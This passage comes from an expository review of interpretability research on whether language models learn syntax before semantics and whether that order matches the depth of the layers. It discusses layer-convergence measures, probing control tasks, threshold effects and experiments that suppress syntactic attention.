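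If "encoded" means where the model stores facts, the order of learning probably doesn't match the order of the layers. Models learn facts late mainly because each fact needs many repetitions and a working mechanism for recall, and neither requires the facts to be in high layers. The same seems to be true of BERT's late gains on names. If "encoded" means where the model extracts facts, world knowledge returns to its expected place in the order of the layers but not in the order of learning, because in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment the model developed extraction before it learned the facts.

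## Whether lower layers finish learning first

The order of learning could match the order of layers even if semantics did not depend on syntax. If a model's lower layers settle into their final state before its higher ones, the model should first learn what the lower layers encode. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, expected models to learn parts of speech before semantic categories because earlier work had found that lower layers encode parts of speech and converge faster.

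Most of the evidence supports *bottom-up convergence*, the idea that lower layers finish learning before higher ones, although the model that Saphra and Lopez trained was an exception. This order is unlikely to be why Pythia models learn syntax early, because even the lowest layers in Pythia kept changing long after a model of the same family had learned subject-verb agreement.

### Comparing a layer with its final state

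To find out when a layer finishes learning, researchers run the same inputs through every checkpoint and compare the layer's vectors with those from the end of training. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because a layer can rotate or rescale its vectors without losing information, and the layers above can adjust to the change.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, developed a comparison that ignores such changes. They treat each neuron (one position in the layer's vector) as the list of values it takes over all the inputs. They first discard the directions in which the layer hardly varies, keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis then finds the combination of neurons at the earlier checkpoint that correlates most strongly with some combination at the final one. It goes on to the next best pair, uncorrelated with those already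 found, until no pairs are left. If there are $c$ pairs and $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair $i$, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \rho_i$$

A plain average counts every direction equally. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found this to be a problem because many directions in their networks were still changing after performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that changed least between an early checkpoint and the middle of training stayed stable afterwards, while the 100 that changed most soon lost their resemblance to their earlier state. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were mostly noise, so they weighted each direction by how much of the layer's output it accounts for.

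A layer can look nearly settled by the weighted average but far from settled by the plain average. Suppose three pairs have correlations of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The plain average is 0.7. If the three directions account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the output, the weighted average is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.89.

### Bottom-up convergence in recurrent models

Most of the 2017 evidence comes from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Layers nearer the input reached their final state sooner, except for the very top layers. Raghu and colleagues then tried *freeze training*, in which they stopped updating the layers one after another from the bottom up. In a ten-layer network, for example, they would freeze layer 1 after a tenth of the run and layer 5 halfway through. Accuracy on new images did not fall and even seemed to improve. The lower layers of these networks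 therefore needed less training, which a similarity curve alone can't show.

Their evidence about language came from a single model, an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of English text. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. Its lower layers converged faster than its higher ones.

Morcos and colleagues then found bottom-up convergence in shallow LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a larger corpus, and in a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2. The deeper model's result changed noticeably when they used a plain average instead of a weighted one. But two simpler distance measures also showed the bottom-up pattern, with more noise, so the weighting can't fully explain it.

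Lower layers may appear to finish learning first partly because each layer's vectors depend on its own weights and on those of every layer below. Suppose that, at some checkpoint, each layer's own weights reduce the similarity to the final state by 5%, and that these losses multiply. The similarity would then be 0.95², or about 0.90, at layer 2 and 0.95¹², or about 0.54, at layer 12. Layer 2 would look more settled even though both layers' weights were equally far from finished. The losses need not build up like this, because an upper layer may not use the directions that are still changing below it. Still, a curve that shows lower layers settling first is better evidence about the layers' vectors than about when their weights stopped learning.

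These experiments support only part of the idea of growth in place. They suggest that lower layers settle before higher ones in recurrent models, but none tested whether a linguistic property first appeared in the layer where it ended up.

### A model whose second layer settled first

Saphra and Lopez tested both layers and linguistic properties. They trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million words and punctuation marks from Wikipedia for 50 passes, saving the model after each one. The first layer settled slightly after the second. They suggest that their result may differ from the 2017 one because their much larger training corpus gave the model enough data in its early passes.

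The timing of their checkpoints suggests a related explanation. They took their first measurement after 227 million tokens, so they would have missed any bottom-up stage within that first pass, just as the XLM-R measurements would have missed an early climb. Two layers also allow only one comparison, and the gap was small.

Saphra and Lopez tracked linguistic properties by training separate LSTMs to predict a label for the next word, then measuring how similar the language model's layers became to those of each labelling network. They did not rely on classifiers trained on the model's vectors. The labels were parts of speech, categories of word meaning, and topic, defined as which of 100 Wikipedia articles the word came from. Two language models that differed only in their starting weights reached a similarity of about 0.64, so the practical maximum is well below 1.

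At the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the network trained on a coarse set of parts of speech and least similar to the one trained on topic. Its similarity to the topic network also took the longest to stabilize. The language model was less similar to the topic network than to a network trained on shuffled topic labels, though its similarity to the topic network rose over time. The finding that coarse parts of speech are learned early is more secure than the finding that they come first, because they no longer consistently came first when the networks labelled the current word instead of the next one.

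The model learned parts of speech before topic although both were measured in the same recurrent layer, so the order didn't depend on a difference in depth. It also didn't depend on the lower layer settling first, since that layer settled second. This is a small model of an older kind, but it shows that the order in which a model learns different kinds of information can differ from the order in which its layers settle.

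Saphra and Lopez offer two explanations for why models learn parts of speech first. Learning syntax may help the model learn meaning, or parts of speech may be so useful for predicting the next word that they slow the learning of rarer and more ambiguous features. They propose to test which is right by training models whose representations are no longer correlated with particular aspects of linguistic structure. Neither explanation requires the layers to finish learning in any particular order.

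The late learning of topic may be specific to recurrent models. In BERT, topic was among the first properties to level off. An LSTM has to retain earlier words that reveal the topic, and Saphra and Lopez suggest that it gets better at this during training. BERT can use all the words of a passage at once, so it may not need to develop that ability first. The two studies also define topic differently, one as the source article and the other as the mailing list.

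Their paper also argues against using classifier probes to study training, because their scores hardly changed from one pass over the training data to the next. But BERT's probing scores rose steeply within its first 133 million tokens of training, less text than the LSTM was trained on before its first checkpoint. The probes may have looked insensitive because the LSTM had already learned most of what they could detect by that checkpoint.

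### Pythia's lower layers settle late

The best comparison for transformers comes from *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025), which builds a dictionary of example vectors for each layer. The method goes through a text and adds a token's vector whenever a combination of the vectors already in the dictionary reconstructs it poorly. Each entry has a label recording which token in which text it came from, so researchers can compare two dictionaries by their labels even if the vectors have rotated.

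The similarity of two checkpoints is the number of entries their dictionaries share, divided by the number of distinct entries across the two. If two dictionaries have four entries each and share three, they have five distinct entries between them, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

Leask and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, comparing each layer except the last with its final state every 10,000 steps. The pattern was bottom-up in all three models, but only the first two layers settled before training ended, and they did so in the last third of the run. At the last comparison before the end, each layer was less similar to its final state than the layer below it.

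Leask and colleagues report that Martinez, Lesci and Buttery had already found the bottom-up pattern in Pythia in 2024. They used CKA, a measure that compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each layer. Because CKA and the dictionaries agree, the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of either method.

The dictionaries may also be more reliable than canonical correlation in transformers. Leask and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2 small with different starting weights and tried to match each layer with the corresponding layer of another copy. Dictionaries gave the right layer 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CKA and 50% for SVCCA. The test compared layers between models, not between checkpoints of one model, but a measure that mismatches neighbouring layers could also be wrong about which of them settled first.

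The Pythia result does little to show whether models learn syntax before semantics. In the 410-million-parameter model, only the bottom two of 24 layers settled. Most of the properties people compare can be read from layers that were still changing when training stopped.

### A property can be readable long before its layer settles

The lowest layers seem not to settle until the last third of Pythia's run, which begins at around step 95,000, but Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000. The models differ in size, but the gap is so large that this can hardly matter. Learning agreement early therefore can't depend on having finished the lowest layers.

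Once a layer has settled, its properties can't become much more or less readable to a newly trained linear probe, but stable readability doesn't imply that the layer has settled. If all the canonical correlations between a checkpoint and the final model are 1, the two sets of vectors differ only by a linear transformation, at least in the directions that the method keeps. The probe should then read any property about equally well from both.

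A layer can also change without affecting a probe's accuracy. If the changes are in directions unrelated to part of speech, a part-of-speech probe will do equally well throughout. Even the part of the space that a probe uses can rotate without any loss of accuracy, as happened in BERT.

The order in which layers settle can differ from the order in which a model learns what they encode. Suppose layer 2 settles at step 100,000 and layer 10 at step 140,000. If coreference becomes readable in layer 10 at step 3,000 and parts of speech become readable in layer 2 at step 5,000, the model has learned coreference first even though its lower layer settled first. Real models may not behave this way, but lower layers settling first doesn't alone rule it out.

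Bottom-up convergence is also a weaker claim than growth in place, so it would be compatible with BERT improving on all the tasks at the same time. It is harder to reconcile with the results for XLM-R, where dependency labels became easier to read from the lower layers late in training, which wouldn't have happened if those layers had already settled.

### Phases that run alike across the layers

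*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how many directions the vectors use in checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2. It found the same sequence of phases across the layers, whereas we might expect each phase to begin in the lower layers and spread upwards if a model developed one layer at a time.

Their main measure, the *effective rank*, depends on how evenly the variation is spread over those directions. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, then

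$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 2 when two directions each have half the variance, and about 1.4 when one has 90% and the other 10%, because the vectors then lie nearly along a single line.

During pretraining, the effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold as the vectors spread out, then fell again as the variance became concentrated in fewer directions. As the rank grew, Pythia's predictions became more like the statistics of short word sequences in its training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved mainly during the second fall. Li and colleagues measured these abilities for the whole model, so their results don't link the abilities to particular layers.

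The intermediate layers went through the same three phases as the last one, which counts against the idea that the lower layers finish developing before the upper ones start. The lower layers could still converge first, because effective rank measures how many directions a layer uses, not which ones. The effective ranks of two layers can rise and fall together while one layer is much closer to its final state. The initial collapse also coincides with the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training, which could affect all the layers at once.

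### Layers that come to depend on one another

A pipeline also requires the upper layers to use what the lower ones compute. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measured how this dependence develops in Pythia, OLMo and Amber, another series with public checkpoints. The paper compared what a layer adds to a vector with and without the change made by a layer below it.

Suppose an upper layer adds 5 to a number on its own, but adds 8 when a lower layer has already changed that number. The extra 3 requires both layers. Kim and Lim divide this joint effect by the upper layer's actual update, which gives 3/8, or about 0.38. For groups of up to six neighbouring layers, they subtract the effects of smaller groups within each group, leaving the part that requires all of its layers.

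In the untrained Pythia-410M, the joint effect was 0.35 for pairs of layers and 0.02 for groups of six. By step 64,000, the last Pythia checkpoint used, it had risen to 0.62 for pairs and 0.98 for groups of six. It grew in all seven models and for every group size from two to six. These values are not shares of the update and can exceed 1.

The joint effects also mattered for prediction, measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text poorly. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint effect for groups of three layers multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2 for removing a random change of the same size. Removing the joint effect raised perplexity more in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly.

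Layers seem to come to depend on each other early in training. In Pythia-1.4B, their joint effects stayed near the initial level until the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, or roughly 1,000 steps. Pythia-1B learned agreement between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. If the two models develop at a similar pace, agreement starts to improve before the dependence between layers has grown measurably, and keeps improving as that dependence grows.

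This is a reason to doubt the simplest form of growth in place. If semantic layers rely on the syntactic layers below them, the layers can't have reached their final arrangement while they work together no more than they did before training. But Kim and Lim did not probe for syntax or semantics. They also leave open whether cooperation between layers makes new abilities possible or develops because the model is already learning tasks that need several steps.

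### Images that a network decides early

The match between training time and depth is more direct in image classifiers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) defines the *prediction depth* of an image as the layer from which the network's answer no longer changes. A simple classifier attached to each of several layers, including the input and the output, finds the 30 training images whose vectors at that layer are closest to the new image's, and predicts a label from their labels.

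If these classifiers predict "dog", "cat", "dog", "cat" and "cat" at layers 0 to 4, and the network's final prediction is "cat", the prediction depth is 3. The "cat" at layer 1 doesn't count because the layer 2 classifier predicts "dog". If every classifier's prediction matches the network's, the image has a depth of 0.

They define an image's learning time similarly, as the training step from which the network's prediction for that image stays the same. Both measures mark where the prediction last changes, one across the layers of a trained network and the other across its training.

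Baldock and colleagues used three kinds of network and four sets of images. To compare prediction depth with learning time, they trained 250 networks of one kind, VGG16, on each set, leaving out a random tenth of the images each time. On average, the networks learned images with a low prediction depth earlier. This trend is in the average learning time at each depth, so many individual images could depart from it.

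Prediction depth agreed well between networks with different random starting weights and between different designs, especially the two that process images in similar ways. Networks were also more accurate on images whose predictions settled in early layers.

The result from Baldock and colleagues is evidence for a kind of rank match between examples, but not for growth in place. They measured prediction depth in trained networks, so the result doesn't show whether the prediction for an easy image was determined in the same layer when the network first learned it.

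It also need not carry over to kinds of linguistic knowledge, because a trend *within* a task can reverse *between* tasks. Here is an invented example:

| Examples | Learned at step | Decided at layer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy dependencies | 10,000 | 5 |
| Hard dependencies | 40,000 | 7 |
| Easy entities | 60,000 | 2 |
| Hard entities | 100,000 | 4 |

Within each task, the model learns easy examples earlier and decides them in lower layers. But it learns dependencies before entities, and decides dependencies in higher layers. Baldock's result could hold perfectly within both tasks even if the model first learned the task it decides in higher layers.

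The comparison with learning time also used images the networks had not trained on. The networks could classify a new picture of a cat because they had learned what cats generally look like. A language model can't infer a person's birthplace from other people's birthplaces this way, so when it learns a fact also depends on how often that fact appears in the training text.

Finally, the probes predict the same label that an image classifier outputs, whereas a language model outputs a word. Part of speech may also become harder to read from the layers near the top, so a probe's part-of-speech label might settle only at a very high layer, or never, even for an easy word.

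A closer test in language would stay within one task. For each word in a set of new sentences, researchers could record the layer and the training checkpoint from which a probe's label no longer changes. Tenney and colleagues already followed such labels through BERT's layers. Repeating this across checkpoints would show whether labels that settle in higher layers also settle later in training.

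## Whether task difficulty or the probe produces both orders

Image classifiers tend to learn easy images early and decide them in low layers. Language models might treat linguistic properties the same way. If parts of speech are simply easier than coreference, a model could learn them sooner and make them readable in lower layers, even if it never used them to work out what a pronoun refers to. The probes and thresholds could also make some properties look early and low. A rank match therefore has at least three possible explanations:

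| Explanation | Reason for the match | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The model computes meaning from sentence structure | Preventing a model from learning syntax also holds back semantics |
| Difficulty | Easy properties need fewer examples and fewer layers | Easy semantic tasks come early and low, and hard syntactic ones late and high |
| Measurement | Probes and thresholds give some tasks a head start | The order changes with the probe or the threshold |

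All three could be partly true. BERT learns the topic of a message early and encodes it in its lower layers, although topic is semantic, and models learn long-range syntax later than local syntax. Both findings fit an explanation based on difficulty better than one based on a simple division between syntax and semantics. But a property can be difficult because it is rare in the training text or because it takes many steps to compute, and only the second is a reason for it to need more layers.

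### What a probe can memorise

A probe can find the right label without using context. "The" is always a determiner, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech from a set of 45 tags. If "dog" gets the tag for prepositions, it counts as a preposition in every sentence. No rule connects the words with their tags, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

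On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy are poor evidence about ELMo, because it can memorise random tags nearly as well as it can predict real ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Edge probing, the method used to find the layer order in BERT, originally had probes with a hidden layer. The linear probes in the checkpoint studies are less able to memorise labels.

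Memorisation can also change the layer order. The table gives the linear probe's results for both ELMo layers and for an untrained recurrent network that takes ELMo's context-free word vectors as input.

| Vectors | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

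Probes predict parts of speech most accurately from layer 1, but their selectivity is highest at layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1 because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses the words' identities to guess their tags. Parts of speech could then appear to be encoded in low layers partly because those layers preserve the words themselves. Tenney and colleagues' expected layer partly avoids this problem because it excludes what the probe achieves from layer 0.

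But higher selectivity doesn't prove that layer 2 encodes parts of speech better, because selectivity also rises when a layer makes words harder to identify, even if the layer contains no more information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang leave open which of the two layers represents parts of speech better.

Other researchers dispute the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* reports that its prompting method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions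 the assumption that a high control score must come from the probe alone. This doubt seems right, because the model's vectors identify the word, which is all the control task requires.

Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) includes one for parts of speech, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes.

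### How much an untrained model already scores

The untrained network in the table came within 0.9 points of ELMo's first layer on parts of speech. It benefited from ELMo's word vectors but had learned nothing about how to use context. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on, it scored 79.9%, compared with 89.7% for ELMo's first layer. Learning from context therefore improved accuracy about ten times as much on dependencies as on parts of speech. Judged by raw accuracy, parts of speech would seem nearly learned before training began.

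Probes on untrained BERT models also score well on parts of speech and coreference. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used probes of the untrained model (step 0) as a control, and reported each later codelength as a percentage of the codelength at step 0. This corrects for what a probe can do with random weights.

The probe can't account for the rise in scores during training. It has the same capacity at every checkpoint, so when BERT's scores rise steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the improvement must come from BERT's vectors. Zhang and colleagues give the probe's constant capacity as a reason to trust comparisons with a randomly initialised model. However, a high score before training can still change when the curve crosses a threshold.

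### How a threshold can reverse the order

The following scores are invented. They show two properties over one training run.

| Step | Parts of speech | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 50 |
| 20,000 | 85 | 75 |
| 50,000 | 86 | 78 |
| 200,000 | 88 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 90 | 80 |

At a threshold of 90% of the best score, the model must score 0.9 × 90 = 81 on parts of speech and 0.9 × 80 = 72 on semantic roles. It reaches these scores at steps 5,000 and 20,000 respectively, so syntax comes first. At a threshold of 97%, the required scores rise to 87.3 and 77.6. The model reaches the score for semantic roles at step 50,000 but the one for parts of speech only at step 200,000, so semantics comes first.

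The high starting score for parts of speech causes part of this. By step 5,000, the model has made 12 of its 20 points of improvement on parts of speech (60%) and 40 of its 70 on roles (57%), so it is learning both at almost the same pace. If the threshold is 90% of the *improvement*, parts of speech must reach a score of 88 and roles a score of 73. Roles then come first by a wide margin, so the same curves can support either order.

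The checkpoint studies use thresholds from 90% to 98%, and an order that changes with the threshold is weak evidence about learning. The choice of threshold is less likely to explain the large gap between grammar and facts in RoBERTa than the small gaps between linguistic tasks.

### How much text each property needs

Zhang and colleagues rescaled each task's learning curve to run from 0 to 1, so that none started ahead. They tested 12 RoBERTa models from an earlier study, three for each training size of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the standard RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, and three untrained copies.

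| Knowledge | Amount of text |
|---|---|
| Syntax: parts of speech, dependencies, constituents | 90% of the improvement by about 10 million words |
| Semantics: entities, roles, coreference and others | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Commonsense: Winograd-style pronouns | Rises clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion |
| Facts and commonsense in LAMA | Mostly grows fastest after 100 million, often still rising at 30 billion |

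The gap between syntax and semantics is small compared with the gap between language and world knowledge. Performance on most of the linguistic tasks followed similar curves, improving fastest at around 1 million words of training data. The commonsense result is less certain because it comes from a small dataset, and scores on Winograd-style puzzles depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. But performance on LAMA's commonsense questions also improved sharply between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

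Zhang and colleagues found that the codelength and accuracy curves were much alike, so using accuracy as the measure is unlikely to explain why these models needed more text for some tasks than for others. They had expected codelength to keep falling after accuracy levelled off, because an earlier study found that RoBERTa encodes many linguistic features long before it prefers them when it generalises.

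These are also separately trained models, not checkpoints of one model. Training stopped when a model no longer improved on held-out text, so a model with 10 million words could see them many times. The experiment shows how much text is enough to learn each property, but this may not match when a model learns it during a single pass through a large corpus. Zhang and colleagues point to T5 results in which about 500 million words, repeated often enough, gave scores on language-understanding tasks similar to those from 34 billion words. If this holds more widely, the number of updates may matter more than the number of different words.

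Models learn syntax slightly before semantics, which fits the idea that learning semantics depends on learning syntax. But the same curves would appear if semantics were harder to learn or rarer in the text. Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that models need more text to learn some properties than others, but they don't show whether dependence or difficulty is the reason.

### Frequency and the number of labels

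Frequency alone could produce large differences in learning time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn each rule or fact. If an example of agreement appears every ten words and a particular fact appears once every 10 million, the model needs 10,000 words of text to learn agreement and 10 billion to learn the fact, even if the fact is no more complicated than the agreement rule.

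Frequency doesn't determine a property's layer the way it affects when the property is learned, so it could make the two orders match only if frequent properties also need fewer layers. This might often be true within syntax. Agreement is frequent and mostly local, while questions that move a word like "what" across a sentence are rare and involve long distances. Models would learn these questions later because they are rare, and might encode them in higher layers because of the distance. The two orders would then match because rare patterns are often long, even if no step depended on another.

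The number of labels is a weaker candidate. A probe that guesses is right half the time on a yes-or-no task but only 2% of the time with 50 equally common labels, so scores on tasks with few labels start higher and can cross a threshold sooner. With many labels, the probe also has fewer examples of each. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used 69 semantic tags and attribute the higher variance in those scores to the many small classes.

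But in BERT, tasks with more labels mostly came first. Part-of-speech tagging has 51 labels and converged early, while sentiment has two and inference three, and both were still improving late in training. The number of labels may make some comparisons less clear, but it can't be the main reason part-of-speech tagging comes first.

### Teaching a network the harder feature first

Observing a training run can't separate the effects of difficulty from those of learning order, because a network normally learns the easy feature first. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated them by choosing which feature to teach first. They trained small networks on lists of 32 digits, each zero or one. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether four other digits included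 an odd or even number of ones. The features were statistically independent and the network had a separate output for each, so neither could serve as a step towards the other.

The networks learned both features perfectly. To measure how strongly they represented each one, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the vectors in the last hidden layer from the feature's value and calculated the share of the variance that this explained. If $\phi(I)$ is the vector for input $I$, with the average vector subtracted, and $\hat{\phi}_f(I)$ is the prediction from feature $f$, this share can be written as

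$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}_f(I) - \phi(I) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(I) \rVert^2}$$

Suppose one feature sets a number in the vector to either −3 or 3, and another sets a second number to either −1 or 1. If both values of each feature are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the features explain 90% and 10% of the total variance. A linear probe could still read both without error.

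The easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When the researchers added the easy feature only after a network had learned the hard one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more of the variance. Learning order therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

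The rest of the gap partly depends on how the hard feature is defined. Four positions can hold 16 patterns of zeros and ones, and a network may represent these patterns separately before it combines them into "odd" or "even". When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance explained by the 16 patterns, the gap remained large in networks that learned both features together. In networks that learned the hard feature first, the easy feature explained more variance than the odd-or-even label alone, but not more than the 16 patterns together, which sometimes had a slight advantage.

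Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks learned both perfectly.

This affects some measures of language models more than others. The syntactic share that Acevedo and colleagues measured in Pythia is also a share of a vector's squared length, so it could be large because parts of speech are simple or frequent rather than because the model uses them more. Probing accuracy is less affected, since a probe can detect a weak feature if there is little noise.

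The study gives less support to the idea that easy features are always encoded in lower layers. Lampinen and colleagues also trained transformers to answer questions about strings of nested brackets. At the end of the encoder, which reads the input, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance in the representations. Just before the output, the type of the first bracket explained the most, although it was the simplest feature. In some image networks, shape was the slowest feature to learn but the most strongly represented. Features that are easier and learned earlier are often represented more strongly, but changing the architecture or the task can break this pattern.

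None of these networks was trained to predict text, and the main experiments measured the strength of features in a single layer. The results show that a bias towards features that are easy and learned early can arise even when the features don't depend on each other. The experiments didn't test whether that bias determines the depth at which a language model encodes syntax and semantics.

### Suppressing syntax during training

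If other abilities build on syntax, a model that can't develop syntax should have trouble with them. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by interfering with the training of the 12-layer BERT. They focused on attention heads that specialise in grammatical links. One head, for example, may connect adjectives to the nouns they describe, as in "ugly nests".

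To follow these heads through training, the researchers chose the best head for each kind of dependency and counted how often its strongest attention connected a word to the one it depends on. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, BERT suddenly became much better at predicting masked words. The specialised heads emerged at the start of this period, and accuracy on the sentence pairs BLiMP uses to test grammar began to rise sharply soon afterwards.

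Scoring answers only as right or wrong can make a gradual rise look sudden. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using the relative probability BERT gave to the better sentence, and the jump remained.

Next, they changed the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on $x_i$, and $\gamma$ measures the strongest attention between the two words in any head and layer. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative one rewards it. A fourth group of models had the penalty only for the first 3,000 steps. These are the averages for three models of each kind after 100,000 steps:

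| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the specialised heads, the sudden grammatical improvement disappeared and the final BLiMP score fell. When they made the heads emerge at a different time, the improvement still came after them. This is better evidence that the improvement depends on the heads than the order in a normal run, where one ability might precede another by coincidence.

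They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities, though they acknowledge that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Syntactic attention seems necessary for the sudden improvement and for the best scores, but not for most of what BLiMP measures. Guessing gives 0.50 on BLiMP, and the models with suppressed syntactic attention scored 0.17 above that, about 71% of the normal models' 0.24 advantage.

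The strength of syntactic attention also didn't predict grammatical ability across the 25 fully trained MultiBERTs. Grammatical ability could still depend on syntactic attention, because a model may need only a certain amount of it, and any fully trained BERT may be well past that amount. Chen and colleagues suggested such a minimum because grammar began to improve before syntactic attention had levelled off when training promoted it.

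The other two groups of models show that learning syntax first isn't always better for later learning. Promoting syntactic attention helped early in training, but it left the grammar score unchanged and greatly reduced the GLUE score. Brief suppression slightly improved the loss, though this advantage faded in longer runs. It also made the specialised heads emerge sooner and more strongly once the penalty ended, whereas long suppression prevented their sudden emergence. Chen and colleagues argue that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that competes with another useful one, which appears around step 6,000 when they suppress syntax. This fits the difficulty explanation, in which a network learns simple solutions early whether or not later ones build on them.

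The penalty may also have affected more than syntax. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them discourages BERT from using nearby context in general. The paper compares early suppression to making BERT ignore how close words are to the masked one. A matched penalty on nearby words that aren't grammatically linked would help separate the two effects.

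### Which test is missing

Chen and colleagues' experiment is evidence that one part of syntax, making grammatical judgements, depends on another, attention between linked words. Its evidence about semantics is much weaker. The suppressed models did worse on GLUE, but they also did worse at predicting words, so general damage could explain the lower score. The penalty applied to heads in any layer, and comparing scores doesn't show where the models encoded semantic roles or coreference.

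Researchers could use the same method to test semantics by delaying syntactic attention and probing each layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and topic at every checkpoint. If meaning depends on structure, the model should also learn roles and coreference late, while topic should change little because a model can often infer it from individual words. If syntax normally comes first only because it is easier, roles and coreference should keep their usual timing. Researchers could also test whether the order of learning determines depth. If a model learned coreference before dependencies but still encoded it in the upper layers, the order of learning could not explain its position there.
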